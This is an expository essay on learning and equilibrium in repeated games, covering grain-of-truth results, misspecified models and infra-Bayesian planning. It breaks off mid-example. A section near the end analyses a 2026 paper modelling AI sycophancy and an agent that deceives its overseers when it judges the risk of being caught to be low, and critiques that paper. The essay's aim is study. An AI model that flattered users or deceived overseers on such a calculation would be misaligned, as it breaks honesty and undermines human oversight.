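Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) prove this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They assume a sequential equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is optimal at every point given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever possible. If we take the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, subtract 1 from each payoff and halve the result, mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection 0, lone defection 2 and lone cooperation −0.5. Suppose n rounds remain and Bob thinks there is a 0.01 probability that Ann can play only tit-for-tat.

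1. If Ann departs from tit-for-tat, she reveals that she is ordinary. Backward induction then applies, and both get 0 from the remaining rounds.
2. Bob can cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for good. If he cooperated in the last round, this gives him at least 0.01n − 0.5. If he defected, he must first spend a round restoring cooperation, and he expects at least 0.01(n − 1) − 1.
3. If Ann plays tit-for-tat, her total stays within 2.5 of Bob's, so she can expect at least 0.01(n − 1) − 3.5.
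4. Suppose Bob has just cooperated. If Ann defects, she gets at most 2 in total. If she cooperates, she expects at least −0.5 now and 0.01(n − 2) − 3.5 later, which is better when n is above 602.

An ordinary Ann therefore copies Bob's moves until about 600 rounds remain. If Bob defects before then, Ann retaliates and he ends up worse off. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the agents cooperate in more than 9,000, provided that no other equilibrium is better for both. They note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

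Even if Bob knows that Ann is ordinary, the two can still cooperate if she isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains from the cooperation too. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in experiments with people and found that it appears to predict their behaviour well.

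This result depends on equilibrium, unlike the bound for short-lived customers, because the third step assumes that Ann correctly anticipates how Bob will respond to tit-for-tat. If she is convinced that he will always defect, she has no reason to build a reputation with him.

### Doubts about payoffs instead of commitment

Besides the unusual agent that can play only tit-for-tat, Kreps and colleagues consider agents that merely have different payoffs. If each agent thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. But other equilibria have no lasting cooperation, and if only one agent's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout.

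Weinstein and Yildiz show that any committed type can be replaced by a "twin" that adds up its payoffs from each round in the ordinary way but doesn't know what those payoffs are. For any plan, they construct a twin for which that plan is the only rationalizable one. The twin expects certain rare types of the other agent to reward it for following the plan, and it also learns from their moves which action is best for it in the last round. Against an ordinary opponent, it gets 0 whatever it does, so it chooses as if it had met one of the rare types. These rare types can have an arbitrarily small total probability, and the ordinary agents behave just as they would if the committed type existed.

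The construction fails if the agents' payoffs cannot vary enough. Suppose it is common knowledge that payoffs in each round are close to those of a game with only one rationalizable outcome. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that there is then only one sequential equilibrium, in which the agents play that outcome in every round, however long the game. In the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting always yields at least 1 more than cooperating within a round, so the result holds if no payoff can differ from these values by 1/2 or more.

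Weinstein and Yildiz leave open whether twins exist for every plan when agents know their own payoffs. An agent still learning what its principal wants might fit the weaker assumption, under which agents can be uncertain about their own payoffs. But precise, trusted certificates of the agents' payoffs would rule out the twins. Cooperation up to a known last round would then need another basis, such as a remaining chance that one agent simply runs tit-for-tat.

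## Do agents that learn from play reach equilibrium?

In the reputation argument, customers gave a small positive probability to one fixed rule, which limited how often a provider following that rule could surprise them. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applies the same idea to both sides of a repeated game. Each agent starts with a belief about the other's strategy, updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to that belief. If each belief gives some positive probability to the strategy the other agent uses, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

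### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

A strategy is a plan for every possible history, so it already covers how an agent changes its behaviour as it learns. Ann is therefore trying to learn a fixed strategy, even if Bob is learning too.

The theorem's main assumption is that each agent initially gives the other's true strategy a positive probability, which is called a grain of truth. Suppose for simplicity that neither agent randomises, and that Ann initially gives Bob's true strategy probability 0.01. Let Pₙ be the probability she initially gave to the first n rounds going as they actually did. As in the reputation argument, Pₙ can fall as n grows but never below 0.01, so it approaches some limit L. After n rounds, Ann gives probability L/Pₙ to all the remaining rounds going as they actually will, and this approaches 1. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version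 of this result that also covers random strategies. By the same count as for the customers, Ann can give Bob's actual next move a probability below 0.9 in at most 43 rounds, though these rounds need not come early.

Ann now has an almost correct forecast of what will happen if she keeps to her strategy, and her strategy is a best reply to her beliefs. She may still be wrong about how Bob would react to moves she never makes. We can define an imaginary Bob who acts like the real one as long as Ann keeps to her strategy, but who reacts to any deviation as she expects, and an imaginary Ann in the same way. If the forecasts are exactly right, the imaginary agents are in a Nash equilibrium and make the same moves as the real pair. If the forecasts are only nearly right, the imaginary agents are in an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than a small amount by deviating. The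 theorem therefore describes the moves an observer would see, and the real agents' full plans may not form an equilibrium.

It also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose Ann and Bob play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and each believes the other plays grim trigger with probability p and permanent defection otherwise. With the totals worked out earlier, grim trigger (30 against itself, 9 against permanent defection) is better than permanent defection (14 against grim trigger, 10 against itself) when p is above 1/17. If both agents start with p = 0.2, they cooperate forever, and if both start with p = 0.04, they defect forever. If Ann starts with 0.2 and Bob with 0.04, she cooperates once and then both defect. In all three cases each belief contains a grain of truth, and after one round each agent predicts the other perfectly.

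If agents' beliefs lack a grain of truth, they can mispredict each other forever. *Sophisticated Reasoning, Learning, and Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Imperfect Feedback* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2023) gives an example with the same payoffs as the format game. Ann thinks Bob wants to take turns, and she is sure he will choose her favourite, B, next. After each mismatch, she finds a new reason to expect him to choose B. If Bob reasons the same way about A, they choose different formats in every round and never get anything.

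A belief can also lack a grain of truth without ruling out any finite history. If Ann is certain that Bob tosses a fair coin each round, she gives every finite sequence of heads and tails a positive probability. But if Bob always shows heads, she will still give heads a probability of 1/2 after a million rounds. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, describes the grain of truth as essentially a weakened form of the coordination in beliefs that Nash equilibrium requires. The obvious way for a designer to secure a grain of truth without knowing the other agent is to have their own agent consider a very wide range of strategies.

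### Why wider beliefs can defeat themselves

John Nachbar argued in papers from 1997 and 2005 that this approach usually fails, because when agents' beliefs cover enough strategies to learn from, their best replies tend to be strategies those beliefs don't cover. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies repeatedly. Ann thinks that Bob shows heads with the same unknown probability in every round, and initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If Bob does play this way, she can learn to predict him, whatever the probability is. After n rounds with h heads, she gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), so to match him she shows heads if he has shown more heads than tails so far, and tails if he has shown fewer. Her choices therefore depend on the earlier rounds. If Bob's belief about her is of the same kind, each has ruled out the way the other actually plays.

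Nachbar's general argument uses what he calls an evil twin. In the channel game, matching on High gives both agents 2 and matching on Low gives both 1. Suppose the agents consider a broad set of strategies, and their beliefs let them learn to predict any strategy in it. "Broad" here means roughly that for each of Ann's deterministic strategies, the set also contains strategies for Bob that react to her moves in any fixed way. One of these is the evil twin, which uses Low whenever she uses High and High whenever she uses Low, so she gets nothing against it. But she also learns to predict its moves, and an agent that can predict the other's move can always get an average of at least 2/3 in this game. Her strategy is therefore not a best reply to what she has come to believe. Every deterministic strategy in the set has such a twin, so none is a best reply after every history that could arise.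 Nachbar extends the argument to random strategies under a further condition on the set.

The argument applies whenever each agent's minmax payoff is higher than the most it can guarantee itself with a single definite action. In the channel game these amounts are 2/3 and 0. In matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, they are 0 and −1. The argument does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because both amounts are 1.

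Norman replies that agents only need to be able to learn the play that their own best replies produce, not every strategy in the set. In the channel game, the evil twin hurts itself as much as it hurts Ann. If Bob could predict that Ann would use High, he would gain by using High too, so a rational Bob who is learning would not keep using Low. Norman calls this requirement "optimizing learnability" and proves that if a set of strategies meets it and contains near-best replies to the agents' beliefs, those replies eventually lead to play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

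To find where the problem remains, Norman considers only twins that play best replies themselves. If Ann uses High, Bob's best reply is High and she gets 2, which is above 2/3, so the contradiction disappears. In matching pennies, Bob's best reply to heads is tails, and Ann still gets −1 whichever side she picks. Norman calls such games MM*. In these games, an agent that commits to any single action gets less than its minmax payoff, even though the other agent responds in its own interest. Rock-paper-scissors is another example. Norman proves that Nachbar's conflict persists in MM* games if the agents are sufficiently impatient.

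Outside MM*, learning is possible but not guaranteed. In one of Norman's examples, two agents play a coordination game, both knowing that strategies depend on at most a certain number of recent rounds. Each considers all such strategies equally likely. If the limit is high enough, some near-best replies in this set eventually coordinate, and both agents learn to predict them. Other near-best replies might behave differently. The result also requires the agents to know a specific limit on memory, because if they knew only that the other agent's memory was finite, strategies that look alike for a long time could still diverge later.

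### Language-model agents that sample

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends this theory to agents built on language models. These models choose their output partly at random, so the paper replaces exact best replies with posterior sampling. The agent randomly draws one strategy that the other agent might be using, with its current beliefs as the probabilities, and then plays a best reply as if the other agent were certain to use that strategy.

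If Ann gives grim trigger a probability of 0.9 and permanent defection 0.1, an exact maximiser in the example above would choose grim trigger, while a sampling agent would choose it with probability 0.9 and defect otherwise. Kang proves that, when payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss from sampling is at most the probability that two independent draws differ, which here is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The loss approaches zero as beliefs concentrate on one strategy.

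Kang makes three assumptions:

- The game lies outside MM*.
- Each agent's belief contains a grain of truth.
- Each sampling agent considers a finite menu of strategies that includes the other's actual strategy. Experience eventually removes its doubt about everything on the menu that would affect its future payoffs.

Kang's main theorem covers agents that learn to predict the path of play and whose strategies eventually become near-best replies to their beliefs. With probability 1, their play from some round on stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. Unlike Norman, Kang allows agents to choose badly at first. A corollary applies the theorem to posterior samplers, provided each agent carries out the plan it has drawn. Kang also proves a version for agents that initially don't know their own payoffs and sample a guess about those too.

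Kang presents this as a guarantee for independently deployed agents, but it is hard to ensure that such agents satisfy the third assumption. If Bob is a sampling agent, his actual strategy includes his menu, his initial beliefs and the random draws he makes while learning. Ann's menu must contain an entry describing all of this, and Bob's must contain the corresponding entry for Ann. Nachbar identified this circularity. Excluding MM* removes one proof that the assumptions conflict, but it doesn't show that any particular pair of agents meets them.

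Kang's description of the excluded class is also not quite accurate. Kang says the first assumption excludes games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors. But an earlier example, in which Bob's developer gains by publishing a program that always plays Left, has no pure-strategy equilibrium either, and it lies outside MM* because Bob gets 2 from that commitment and his minmax payoff is 1.

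### A test with one model

Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. They played five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game with opposed preferences, a game between two sellers who gain by taking turns to run promotions, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a seller who chooses quality and a buyer. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, after which it continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Each condition had 20 runs.

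The agents used one of three decision rules. Under the first, the model chose an action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. Under the second, it predicted the other agent's next move before choosing an action. Under the third, posterior sampling, it picked a label for the other agent's strategy from a menu. The procedure then simulated candidate strategies against the labelled strategy and used the one that scored best. Kang's theory implies that predicting one move ahead can lead agents to an equilibrium of the one-round game but will not generally sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

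In the first test, Kang counted how often the agents' actions in rounds 190 to 200 matched either an equilibrium of the one-round game or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in the quality game. The test is easy to pass, since constant defection scores 100% in the prisoner's dilemma.

The second test counted only actions on one specified cooperative path. Posterior sampling scored between 99.5% and 100%, and the other two rules scored 0% in every game. In a third test, the agents saw only noisy observations of their own payoffs instead of the payoff table. The scores for the cooperative path were as follows:

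| Game | Known payoffs: sampling | Unknown payoffs: direct choice | Unknown payoffs: one-move prediction | Unknown payoffs: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Quality | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The gap between the rules is large, but these tests don't show agents discovering how to cooperate. The prompt described the cooperative strategies and asked each agent to expect the other to follow them. Kang therefore interprets success in the second test as carrying out a target path given favourable beliefs. The menu of strategies also helped, because Kang left out those that would share the target's cooperative path and its punishments to ensure that experience could identify the right strategy.

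Both agents were also copies of the same model with the same instructions, so the trials can't show what happens when one developer's list of candidate strategies omits the one that another developer's agent uses. The model did not sustain cooperation by reasoning alone, since the successful rule added a simulation of each candidate strategy. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the theorem: an agent can plan well enough to keep cooperating if the other agent's strategy is on its list and it has a reason to expect that strategy.

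### Exploiting a learner

An agent that learns only to predict the next move also gives others a reason to manipulate it. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, considers learning rules that use an agent's own payoffs and the history of play but not the other agent's payoffs. Some of these rules lead to an equilibrium of the one-round game in every finite game if both agents follow them. But Schipper finds that an agent that expects to face the whole range of two-player games would not want to follow such a rule if the other agent does, because teaching the other agent is more profitable.

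The service game from the reputation argument illustrates why. Suppose Bob is a regular customer who follows a rule of this kind. In the one-round equilibrium, Ann makes no effort, Bob buys Basic and she gets 1. But she can behave exactly as she would if her payoffs made effort always her best action. Bob can't see her payoffs, so his rule must respond as it would to an agent with those payoffs, and he comes to buy Premium. Ann then gets 2 in every round. Play never settles into an equilibrium of the one-round game, because she could always gain in the current round by skipping the effort.

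Schipper shows that a teacher can secure at least its Stackelberg payoff, averaged over all games. The negative result also holds for several narrower classes, including games with two actions per agent. It does not hold for games that can be solved by one round of removing weakly dominated actions, where agents have nothing useful to learn about one another. It also does not hold for games in which both agents prefer the same outcome to all others.

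Kalai and Lehrer's agents already allow for teaching, because they choose best replies in the repeated game and so consider how their moves will affect what the other agent does later. This is one reason their theorem leads to equilibria of the repeated game, which can be quite different from equilibria of a single round.

### Building in a grain of truth

The circularity would disappear if we could find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that very set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) construct one in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, using a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether some program outputs 1 with probability above p, where the program in question may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. It may answer at random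 if the probability is exactly p. (It has similar freedom with programs that may never finish.)

The random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. An oracle that always gave a definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers yes half of the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that probability either answer is allowed.

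The same thing happens in matching pennies. Ann's program checks whether Bob's shows heads with probability above 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob's program checks the same about Ann's, but shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If Ann's probability of heads were above 1/2, Bob would always show tails, so Ann would always show tails too, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 is ruled out in the same way. So both must show heads with probability 1/2, as in the Nash equilibrium.

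Leike and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can compute, which includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute. An agent can assign positive probability to every strategy in the set, use the oracle to compare the expected payoffs of its actions, and let the oracle break ties. A program with access to the oracle can compute the resulting best reply, so that reply is also in the set. If both agents are built this way, each one's belief contains a grain of truth.

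This does not contradict Nachbar's result. An evil twin can exploit a deterministic strategy by predicting each move, but it can't exploit the random choices an oracle program makes when the program is indifferent. For random strategies, Nachbar's result assumes that the set also contains a deterministic stand-in for each one, which plays only moves that the original makes with at least some minimum probability. A strategy that lets the oracle break ties may not have such a stand-in.

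When the rules of the environment are also unknown, an agent that always maximises its expected payoff may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. Leike and colleagues show that agents can do better with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, acts on it for a while and then draws again. Such agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extend the construction to computable extensive-form games. For known repeated games, they obtain convergence in Kalai and Lehrer's sense.

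No ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle exactly. A program can compute a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on each answer, but it can't determine when a guess has become final. So although the construction proves that wide beliefs and best replies are compatible, it doesn't provide a practical design.

The agents must also share an oracle, so some of their beliefs agree from the start. In the channel game, suppose each agent's program uses High if the oracle says the other will use High with probability above 1/3. An oracle could consistently answer yes about both programs, answer no about both, or answer at random so that each uses High with probability 1/3. These possibilities correspond to the game's three Nash equilibria, and the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. If developers separately approximated different oracles, their agents could still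 end up on different channels.

### Moves that nobody makes

An agent that perfectly predicts everything it sees may still be wrong about what it never sees. In the bribery game, suppose Ann never offers a bribe because she expects Bob to report her, although he would accept. However often they play, she observes nothing that contradicts this conjecture. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best reply to a conjecture that correctly predicts everything the agent observes.

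The absence of an offer is also a possible Nash equilibrium outcome here, because Bob, who never faces an offer, could just as well plan to report one. Battigalli and Bordoli note that this is true in general for two agents that don't randomise and that see every move by the end of each round. With less feedback, self-confirming equilibria can produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium would. The following example is modelled on one of theirs, with payoffs chosen for illustration. Ann can stay out, in which case both get 0, or go in, which leads to this game:

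| After In | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Up** | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann: Down** | −2, 0 | −2, −1 |

After the round, each agent sees its own payoff but not the other's last move. Suppose Ann goes in and plays Up because she expects L, and Bob plays L because he thinks she is playing Down. Ann gets 1, as she expected. Bob gets 0, but L gives him 0 whatever Ann does, so he learns nothing about her choice. They can keep playing this way indefinitely, even though Bob would get 1 by switching to R.

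A patient Bob might try R to find out what Ann does. Suppose he thinks that Ann makes the same choice every round, whatever he does, and that this choice is Up with probability u. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying R gains him 10 if she plays Up, because he would then continue with R. If she plays Down, he loses 1 once and returns to L. His expected gain is 10u − (1 − u), so he should experiment if u is above 1/11. The wrong belief can persist if Bob is impatient or nearly certain of Down.

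### Combining learning with strategic reasoning

Forward induction could also correct Bob's mistake. Ann does better by staying out than by entering and playing Down, so if she enters, Bob must expect her to play Up, and he plays R. If Ann foresees this, she stays out. Strong rationalizability therefore leaves only Out, while learning alone allows both Out and the outcome in which Bob mistakenly plays L.

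Battigalli and Bordoli combine the two by assuming that agents reason as strong rationalizability requires throughout the repeated game, and that from some round on each agent gives positive probability to what it will actually observe. They call the second condition an observational grain of truth. It is weaker than a grain of truth about strategies because agents may remain wrong about anything they don't observe. It also allows any finite number of complete surprises before that round.

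Their main result is that agents that care only about the current round will, from some round on, play a self-confirming equilibrium of the one-round game in every round, supported by conjectures consistent with strong rationalizability. The equilibrium may change from one round to the next, as when the agents in the format game alternate between A and B. Conversely, agents that meet the conditions can produce any sequence of these equilibria. Battigalli and Bordoli also prove that when agents value future payoffs too, play and beliefs approach a self-confirming equilibrium of the whole repeated game, again with strongly rationalizable conjectures.

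Strategic reasoning limits what agents here may believe about moves they never see, which observation can't do. But the learning condition, an observational grain of truth, is again close to the conclusion. In Battigalli and Bordoli's setting, where agents don't randomise, this condition holds exactly when an agent eventually becomes able to predict its own observations.

Agents could go further and reason about what others must have observed. In another of Battigalli and Bordoli's examples, two agents choose among four places in a row, numbered 1 to 4. Each wants to be as close as possible to the other but sees only the distance between them. If Ann is at 2 and Bob is at 3, she knows only that he is at 1 or 3. If she considers these equally likely, moving doesn't improve her expected payoff, so she may stay, and Bob may stay at 3 for the same reason. This is a self-confirming equilibrium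 with rationalizable conjectures. But if Bob were at 1, he could infer from the distance of one step that Ann was at 2, and he would join her there. Ann can therefore conclude that he is at 3. Rubinstein and Wolinsky's rationalizable conjectural equilibrium rules out the agents staying at 2 and 3 because it assumes common knowledge that all agents' conjectures fit what they see. Battigalli and Bordoli know of no formal result showing that learning leads to this stronger kind of equilibrium.

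## What if the truth is outside everything an agent considers?

Agents can learn to predict one another if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, but developers who work separately can't ensure this. An agent's model is misspecified if none of the possibilities it considers is true. In the reputation argument, for instance, customers might misjudge what ratings a committed provider would get. Theorists have studied two kinds of agent in this situation. One uses ordinary probabilities and comes to believe whichever wrong model fits best. The other assigns no probabilities to part of what others do and plans for the worst.

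### The best-fitting wrong model

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate the first kind with coin tosses. Suppose Bob tosses a fair coin every round, but Ann considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. All four are wrong, yet Bayes' rule makes her almost certain of 0.6. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 have grown by a factor of (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰, or about 800.

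In general, Ann's belief concentrates on the model with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, the measure used in the noisy ratings example. Here the relative entropy is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.02 for the model with 0.6, and 0.09 for the one with 0.3. If two models fit equally well, her belief may never settle. For example, if she considered only 0.25 and 0.75, she would swing forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other. In matching pennies, she would alternate between long stretches of showing tails and long stretches of showing heads, usually expecting to win about three rounds in four.

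Bob's coin is the same whatever Ann does, but an agent's actions often affect the data it learns from. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the theory to this case. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, two conditions hold for each agent:

1. Its strategy is a best reply to its belief.
2. Its belief gives positive probability only to those of its models that best fit the outcomes of the strategies actually in use.

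We measure fit by averaging the relative entropy over the agent's own actions, weighted by how often it takes each one, so actions it never takes don't count. If an agent's models include the truth, the best-fitting ones correctly predict everything it observes, and the result is a self-confirming equilibrium. A misspecified agent may instead keep making wrong predictions about things it observes regularly.

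Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has a Berk-Nash equilibrium, though it may require mixed strategies. They also prove that if learning agents' behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. But these agents treat the environment as stationary and ignore how their own moves affect what others do later, so the convergence result doesn't cover threats or reputations.

### How a wrong model confirms itself

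Suppose Ann and Bob sell competing products. If Ann charges p and Bob charges r, she sells 12 − 2p + r units, apart from random noise, and Bob's sales follow the same rule. Both sellers pay the same cost per unit, which is 0 in some rounds and 3 in others, and they know it before they set prices. Sellers who understood the market would charge 4 when the cost is 0 and 6 when it is 3.

Now suppose each seller's software ignores the competitor. It assumes sales fall along a straight line as its own price rises, and estimates that line from past sales. If both sellers charge 6 when the cost is 0 and 7.5 when it is 3, Ann sells an average of 6 units at the lower price and 4.5 at the higher one. The line 12 − p fits both averages exactly, and the most profitable prices on that line are the 6 and 7.5 she already charges. The same is true for Bob, so this is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

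The sellers underestimate how many customers a price cut would attract, because their prices have always moved together. If Ann charged 4.5 while the cost was 0 and Bob stayed at 6, she would sell 9 units and earn 40.5 instead of 36, but her software predicts that she would sell only 7.5 units and earn 33.75. She might dismiss a single surprising result as noise, although regular experiments would reveal a steeper line. The sellers unintentionally charge exactly the prices a cartel would choose.

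A wrong model can also keep an agent from settling on one action, because the data from each action make another look better. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller with no costs can charge 2 or 10, and would sell 34 units on average at the lower price and 2 at the higher one. The seller considers only straight demand lines that predict between 33 and 40 sales at a price of zero and between 3 and 3.5 fewer sales for each unit increase in price. If it always charges 2, the only line that fits its average sales predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, which would bring in 100 instead of 68. If it always charges 10, every line that fits predicts more revenue at 2. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 otherwise.

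### Justifying actions by the data they produce

Behaviour may never converge, and convergence can be difficult to prove. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) offer a prediction that doesn't require it. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play within the set. The Berk-Nash rationalizable actions form the largest such set.

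An analyst can find this set by elimination. In each round, the analyst considers every way agents might divide their play among the remaining actions, works out which models would best fit the resulting data, and removes any action that no belief in those models can justify. Esponda and Pouzo prove that the final set contains every action agents keep returning to, however long they play. If only one action remains for each agent, play converges to those actions.

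If both agents in a two-player game have correct models, the prediction is the same as ordinary rationalizability, because every conjecture Ann might have about Bob's surviving actions has a possible record of play that would support it. With more players, the prediction can be narrower than rationalizability with correlated conjectures.

### Sycophancy as a learned mistake

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain misbehaviour in AI systems. In its main model, an assistant either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, and then learns whether its answer won approval. The assistant assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a world in which users like both answers, or neither.

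Suppose agreement actually wins approval 60 percent of the time and correction 90 percent. An assistant that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, infers that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An assistant that always corrects estimates θ at 0.1 and keeps correcting. An assistant that has done some of each counts both approved agreements and rejected corrections as evidence for a higher θ. If a is the share of its answers that agreed, its estimate is 0.6a + 0.1(1 − a), which is above 0.5 when a is above 0.8. An assistant that has agreed more than 80 percent of the time will therefore tend to keep agreeing, although correcting would win approval more often.

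Xu and colleagues prove that the long-run result depends on whether each approval rate is above or below 50 percent:

| Approval rates | Assistant with the wrong model | Assistant that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement above 50%, correction below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Correction above 50%, agreement below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 50% | Either habit can persist | Chooses whichever rate is higher |
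| Both below 50% | Neither habit can persist alone | Chooses whichever rate is higher |

Even if we reward honesty more than agreement, this assistant will therefore be honest only if agreement fails more often than it succeeds. The same proof covers hallucination if we replace agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a less polished truth.

Xu and colleagues describe a cycle that occurs when both rates are below 50 percent, in which each action leads to a belief that favours the other action. They find no equilibrium in this case, but they consider only pure actions. If the rates are 40 percent for agreement and 30 percent for correction, an assistant that weights everything in its record equally will settle into agreeing about two thirds of the time, which is a mixed Berk-Nash equilibrium.

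### Deception and unimaginable risks

In another of their models, an agent can deceive its overseers but may get caught. Suppose honesty is worth 4, successful deception 10 and getting caught −10. Deception is then better than honesty only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.3. The true chance is 0.5, so honesty is better.

If the agent doesn't consider any chance of getting caught above 0.2, no amount of evidence will make it honest. Even if it gets caught half the time, the risk in its best-fitting model is still 0.2, at which deception is worth 6. If it considers only chances above 0.3, it is always honest.

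The remaining case is an agent that considers every risk from 0.1 to 0.6. Here both actions are Berk-Nash rationalizable, because an agent that never deceives gets no evidence about the risk and could believe it is low. But a Bayesian agent that remembers its past would learn that the risk is 0.5 if it kept deceiving, and would then stop for good. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that deception can persist in this way therefore doesn't follow for such an agent. By Esponda and Pouzo's theorem, lasting actions are rationalizable, but a rationalizable action may be unable to last. The conclusion is more plausible for a language model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, since it could make the same mistake every time.

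### Do the experiments support the theory?

Xu and colleagues tested six models from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. One experiment covered sycophancy, hallucination and simple deception, and another deception under risk. They report that the models' behaviour matched the predicted boundaries and was safe only within narrow ranges of rewards. They say these results "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium models.

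That conclusion is too strong, because the same pattern can have simpler explanations. An assistant might repeat an action if it has won approval more than half the time and otherwise switch. This rule gives the same four cases as the table, without any belief about how the two approval rates are related. An assistant could also get stuck in an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium even if the possibilities it considers include the truth. If it treats the two rates as independent, starts out thinking that corrections win approval half the time, and never tries one, it will keep agreeing, which wins approval 60 percent of the time.

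A better test would show a model feedback only on answers that agree with the user, then ask it to predict how much approval it would get for correcting the user. The theory implies that this prediction should fall as approval for agreement rises. Even this test would show how a trained model responds to information in its context, whereas Xu and colleagues attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback. Their paper also treats the user as a fixed source of feedback, not as another strategic agent, so it provides only indirect evidence about encounters between agents.

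### Hypotheses that leave things open

In Esponda and Pouzo's theory, agents never consider that their whole set of models might be wrong, and no observation directly refutes the set. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes the other approach, infra-Bayesianism, as a framework for learning when no hypothesis the agent considers describes the real world.

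An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything Bob might do. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of permitted probability distributions and leaves open how Bob's behaviour is chosen from that set. Ann plans for the worst case her hypothesis permits. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, applies this approach to repeated games. It uses simplified hypotheses that specify only which moves Bob may make in each of finitely many situations.

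For example, Ann might suppose that Bob cooperates whenever she does, which leaves open what he does when she defects. If this hypothesis is true, then in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, she can guarantee herself 3 per round by cooperating but only 1 by defecting. The value of a hypothesis is the highest average payoff she can guarantee herself if it is true, which here is 3.

Ann needs to know her own payoffs but not Bob's. She starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a probability for each, and proceeds as follows:

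1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far.
2. Among these, find the ones with the highest value.
3. Draw one of them at random, using their initial probabilities.
4. Follow the best plan for that hypothesis until Bob makes a move that it rules out, then return to the first step.

Ann is therefore pessimistic about whatever her current hypothesis leaves open, but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Her list always includes the hypothesis that Bob may do anything. Nothing he does can contradict it, so she always has at least one hypothesis left.

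### Two agents lower their demands

In the following example, Ann and Bob both use this procedure for the prisoner's dilemma, and each has six hypotheses. Ann's are:

| Hypothesis about Bob | Value |
|---|---|
| He always cooperates. | 5 |
| He cooperates whenever Ann cooperates or has just done so. | 4 |
| He cooperates whenever Ann does. | 3 |
| He does so only once Ann has defected twice in a row. | 3 |
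| He does so only once Ann has cooperated twice in a row. | 3 |
| He may do anything. | 1 |

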